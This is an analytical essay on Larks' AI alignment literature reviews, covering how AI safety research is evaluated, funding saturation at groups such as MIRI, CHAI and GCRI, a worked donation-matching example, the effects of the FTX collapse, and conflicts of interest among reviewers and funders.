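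Citation counts have other problems. They favour topics with many researchers, and MIRI's third-place total included papers from before it stopped publishing most of its work. A paper can also attract citations without changing what other people do. In 2018 Larks praised DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments for testing whether AI systems behave safely. But among the papers that cited it over the following year, Larks found only one that had used the environments.

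### Does more research help?

Alex Flint, who had helped Larks check earlier editions, responded to the 2020 review with an essay, *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He admired Larks for reading the papers and forming a judgment instead of just counting them. But he thought the conclusions depended on recognising "depth", meaning how far work really advances understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Flint doubted anyone could recognise it quickly. He thought it would be very hard to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had mattered, even with years of hindsight.

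Flint objected mainly to Larks' theory of progress, in which solving interesting problems gives the field prestige and so attracts more researchers. Flint called this "completely wrong". He compared the field to a company or a large computer program, where important work usually gets harder as they grow, because most people struggle to ignore the mess around them. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted funders to aim for depth and treat growth as an unfortunate side effect.

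Larks had already conceded part of this, complaining in the 2018 and 2020 editions that the field's success had attracted many weak papers, including some that amounted to telling machines to learn ethics from data. Peer review did little to stop them, and Larks worried that they would waste researchers' time and put off talented newcomers. But Larks still thought the field's growth was good overall, and mostly avoided criticising weak papers by name.

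Linda Linsefors, a founder of the research training programme AI Safety Camp, thought Flint exaggerated the harm. She argued that researchers can ignore most of what others publish, and said a MIRI researcher had told her that he hardly read other people's work. She thought the pressure to publish constantly did more to prevent deep work in universities. Flint replied that he was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to contribute, and objected only to using prestige and other incentives to draw people in.

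Linsefors' point also applies to Larks' method. A donor who compares each year's papers with each year's budget gives researchers another reason to publish often, even if their best work would take several years. Larks hoped that output would not vary too much from year to year, and tried to mention cases where it did. A longer review period would have reduced the pressure to publish often, but donors would have waited longer to find out that a group had stopped producing useful work.

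## Large funders, small donors and conflicts of interest

A group can do excellent research and still be a poor choice for a small donor if its good projects already have enough money. This is called funding saturation. Larks saw it at a few new groups in 2016 and at many of the best groups by 2021, but never claimed that the whole field had enough money.

### How the claim grew

In 2016 Larks advised against giving to OpenAI, which had $1 billion in pledges, and to CHAI, which had enough to get started. AI Impacts, which Larks added to the review later, apparently didn't need more money either. But none of the organisations that Larks asked to check a draft said they had stopped seeking donations.

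A year later Larks called the situation tough for an outside donor, partly because some of the groups doing the best work were well funded. Open Philanthropy had just granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. For donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment, the grant was a sign of MIRI's quality. But it also made further donations less valuable if MIRI had diminishing returns to funding.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI $13.4 million over three years, mostly for AI safety. That came to about $4.5 million a year, more than three times what FHI had spent in 2016. Larks wrote that the field was gaining both money and researchers, and that both "make it increasingly hard for individual donors". The 2021 edition repeats those words. Larks did not say whether donors would find it harder to choose a charity or harder to make a difference. More researchers would mainly make choosing harder,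 because there are more papers to read, while more money would mainly make it harder to make a difference.

In 2019 Larks still found four places to donate. In 2020 Larks again thought FHI needed people more than money, but FHI wrote afterwards to say it would still appreciate donations.

Larks made the strongest claim in 2021. Many of the groups that Larks thought did the best research were companies or had "strong financing for their current plans", and others disclosed too little to be judged. But reserves varied enormously:

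| Organisation | Cash and pledges, late 2021 | Planned spending, 2022 | Runway as Larks estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11m | $1.75m | 6.2 years |
| MIRI | $30m | $6m | 5.2 years |
| Ought | $3.8m | $2m | 1.9 years |
| GCRI | $0.6m | $0.35m | 1.7 years |
| BERI | $2.4m | $2m | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | $0.34m | $0.65m | 0.5 years |

Unusual events had helped the two richest groups. MIRI had received its cryptocurrency windfall, and the pandemic had kept CHAI's spending well below plan. AI Impacts had shrunk to one or two people and wanted to hire again, and it had enough money for about six months of its new budget.

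### What a large funder does to a small gift

In the simplest case, a funder pays for everything a group can usefully do. In 2021 Redwood Research, a new Berkeley group that tested safety ideas on working AI systems, said more money would not help it produce much more. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, raised about $50 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and Larks assumed it needed no other donors.

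Open Philanthropy said it planned to fund roughly half of MIRI's budget. Some charities argued that this kind of limit effectively doubled other people's donations. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without those donations.

In this invented example, a donor is considering a $100,000 gift to a charity whose large funder will pay no more than half of its budget. In the first two rows below, the charity cannot find enough other donors, so every dollar it raises brings in another from the large funder. In the last two rows, the charity stops fundraising once it reaches a fixed target of $2 million.

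| Situation | Other small donors | This donor | Large funder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of donors, no gift | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $1.8m |
| Short of donors, with gift | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $2.0m |
| Fixed target, no gift | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $2.0m |
| Fixed target, with gift | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $2.0m |

The same gift adds $200,000 to the charity's budget in one case and nothing in the other. A donor who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect it to add $100,000, the same as if there were no large funder. With a fixed target, the gift still frees $100,000 for somebody else to spend on whatever they like next best, which may have nothing to do with AI.

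The MIRI grant differed somewhat from both cases because Open Philanthropy had already fixed the amount, at an average of $1.25 million a year. That was about two-thirds of what MIRI spent in 2017 and about a third of what it then hoped to spend in 2019. A small gift in 2017 could not change those payments, though it might have affected the size of the next grant.

Larks disliked the policy because charities had to spend money finding other donors, who had to do their own research, and good projects went without funding if nobody filled the gap. Larks also considered it somewhat dishonest for charities to advertise donation matching, but admitted to having once been a matching donor. GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy grew out of, had criticised matching offers in 2011.

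Oxford required institutes to have the money for a whole contract before hiring anyone, which was one of Larks' reasons for not giving to FHI or the Global Priorities Institute in 2018. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year and needs a five-year contract, the institute needs $500,000 before the work can start. A $10,000 gift may therefore sit in the bank until others have given the rest, even if the institute badly needs the money.

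Parent companies or investors paid for the safety teams at company labs. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft was investing $1 billion in OpenAI. Larks was glad that so much good work was happening inside companies, but thought donors could do little to support it and suggested that readers apply for jobs there instead.

Donors could not always avoid these problems by earmarking their gifts. BERI let donors choose which university group to support, but Larks guessed that this made almost no difference for small gifts, because BERI could shift its other money to compensate. Larks had raised a similar worry in 2016 about the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre had dropped a policy meant to prevent such offsetting.

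### Where money was still short

GCRI is the clearest counterexample. In 2018 it had about $280,000, of which $250,000 came from one recent donation. The rest would have covered less than three months' spending. GCRI wanted $1.5 million for the next three years so that its main researchers could work full-time. In 2016, CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had argued that GCRI was less able than some other groups to attract large funders, and so had never had a chance to show what it could do with more money.

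Large funders were not necessarily mistaken, since they may have looked at GCRI and decided that it was not good enough. But a small donor who rated it as highly as Larks did could make a real difference there, while MIRI and FHI already had millions.

Researchers without an employer were also short of money. Larks' 2018 plan to pay people for useful work they had already done was partly a response to this, since funders mostly paid in advance. The plan suited a small donor, because a few thousand dollars could matter to one person. But researchers without savings could not wait until they had finished the work to be paid.

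The Long-Term Future Fund was supposed to find small projects of this kind. In its first year it made one fairly small AI safety grant and kept 96% of its money. Nick Beckstead managed the fund while also working at Open Philanthropy, and Larks thought the field should not depend so heavily on one person, however good. After complaints from donors, the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the management in 2018. Larks was sceptical that this would help, because Beckstead must already have come across plenty of projects and could have funded them. A commenter replied that the new managers, unlike Beckstead, probably had no larger source of money that was easier to use. Larks called this a good point.

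The fund probably left money unspent because it had too few people to find and approve grants. Its later record suggests that good projects had gone unfunded. In 2021 it granted about $5 million, roughly two-thirds of it for AI. Larks would have made about 85% of the grants by value, and thought that some applications the fund narrowly rejected in May also deserved money.

Larks also became more willing to let a grant-maker choose which projects to fund. In 2018 Larks declined to give to the Future of Life Institute, another grant-maker, preferring to judge charities directly. From 2019 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, and in 2021 gave only to that fund, though BERI was probably the second choice. Larks wanted the fund to have more money than it needed, so that skilled people could count on making a career out of its grants. This is a good reason to give even to a well-funded grant-maker,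 since researchers may not leave a secure job for a grant that nobody is likely to renew.

Whether a charity looks saturated also depends on how much money it should have in reserve. A commenter on the 2018 review objected to Larks' one-year limit on reserves, because a charity that raises money once a year would come close to bankruptcy every winter. With 18 months' reserves, it would have at least six months to recover from a bad fundraising drive. Larks first defended the limit, then conceded that it left a charity relying on other donors to rescue it the following December and that 18 months might be fairer. MIRI had about 18 months' expenses in reserve at the time, so the longer limit would make its reserves about right rather than too large.

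### After 2021

Larks expected the money to keep growing. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was setting up a foundation with Beckstead in charge, and Larks predicted it would make large, thoughtful grants. The foundation's Future Fund promised more than $100 million in 2022, for AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Beckstead and the rest of the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others worried they would have to return money they had already spent.

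Small donations mattered more after the collapse. In 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said that it was unusually short of money, and Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that other people gave, up to a limit. The collapse showed that a field with a few very large funders can go from plenty to shortage within weeks, though it did not prove Larks wrong about 2021, when many groups did have plenty. A donor who had held money back in 2021 could have used it well in 2023.

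Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is still one of the field's largest funders. More money may soon come from people who became rich by building AI, such as Anthropic's co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of this goes to AI safety, small donors will again find it harder to fill funding gaps. Fewer safety researchers will also be able to criticise Anthropic without criticising a possible funder.

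### Reviewers with ties to the reviewed

In 2021, Larks described a similar problem with Open Philanthropy, which was so dominant that almost everyone able to evaluate it had received its money or might want it. Larks praised its staff as extremely capable but checked some of its results. Open Philanthropy funded promising students' PhDs in AI, and Larks looked up what the 2018 and 2019 groups had published. More than half seemed to have produced nothing relevant to safety between 2019 and 2021, and only two had worked on a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy said the programme was partly meant to build a community, but Larks saw little sign that the students worked together. A small donor may have little effect on what such a funder can afford, but can still point out grants that seem to be achieving little.

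Personal ties had worried Larks from the start. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy listed its staff's connections to the people they were assessing. Larks found the list "painful to read". Larks thought that an analyst should not share a house with the subjects of a review or date their colleagues, and complained that Open Philanthropy openly gave low priority to avoiding such conflicts. The ties do not seem to have made the review flattering, since it contained many criticisms and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than it could have. But outsiders could not know how a reviewer without those ties would have judged MIRI.

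Larks also objected to a conflict of interest at MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky owned a significant share of Arbital, a start-up that published explanations of mathematics, and MIRI paid him to write about AI risk for Arbital's website. Donors' money was paying for work that could make his shares more valuable. Larks had expected Arbital to fail, and it had failed by the end of 2017. Larks was pleased that Yudkowsky was spending less time on it, but puzzled that he was still working on it at all.

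Larks disclosed milder ties to the organisations under review. Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it had a different name, had once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at most of the main organisations. Larks reported no romantic ties, and no financial ties except as a donor. In 2017, GCRI was the only group in the main comparison where Larks had no friends, and Larks suggested that readers worried about bias should rate GCRI more highly.

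The donations do not show obvious favouritism. Larks gave to GCRI four years in a row, and stopped giving to MIRI despite the friendships and the fellowship. But CHAI, where Larks also had friends, received donations three years running. Friendship can also affect a review less visibly, for example by making it easier to get questions answered or harder to write harsh criticism.

The charities also had some influence over the reviews. In 2021, Larks sent draft sections to representatives of at least 22 organisations. This was a sensible way to catch mistakes, especially about budgets, but readers could not see what had changed as a result. Organisations could also drop out of the comparison, as FHI and BERI had. When Larks deleted BERI's section, Larks also withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. That wording suggests the section had been at least partly favourable,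 so BERI was probably not just hiding criticism. Still, if any charity can withdraw after seeing its review, readers cannot be sure that the remaining groups are a fair selection.

Larks' own conflicts of interest became much more serious in 2021, when Larks acquired many new ones and could not disclose them all because of another ethical obligation. Larks admitted to having criticised other people for being lax about conflicts, and asked readers not to treat the 2021 donation as a recommendation. Readers could not tell which judgments the undisclosed conflicts might have affected, or in which direction, whereas in 2017 they could adjust for Larks' friendships because they knew which groups were involved.

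The fund that Larks chose that year had disclosure problems too. Its website was about eight months out of date and left out 55 grants worth around $3.5 million. It had also started letting people apply for grants anonymously, which Larks thought would make it harder for donors to check the fund's work. Larks gave anyway, because the fund had privately shared enough information and its support for individual researchers seemed extremely valuable. Larks knew two of the fund's four managers reasonably well.

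Larks asked other organisations where, other than to themselves, they would most like to see money go, and the Long-Term Future Fund came first by a wide margin. The respondents knew the field well, but some may have hoped for a grant from the fund, and Larks warned that the method favoured groups with good social connections. Larks thought most of the answers were honest and the fund's lead was too large to ignore.

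Larks had long preferred public evidence, believing that inside information always favours people's friends. But there was little public evidence about the fund's recent grants or MIRI's research. Larks had seen the fund's private reports and could reasonably trust them more than MIRI's unseen results. Readers had not seen the reports, so they had to trust Larks, who had told them to assume a conflict of interest.
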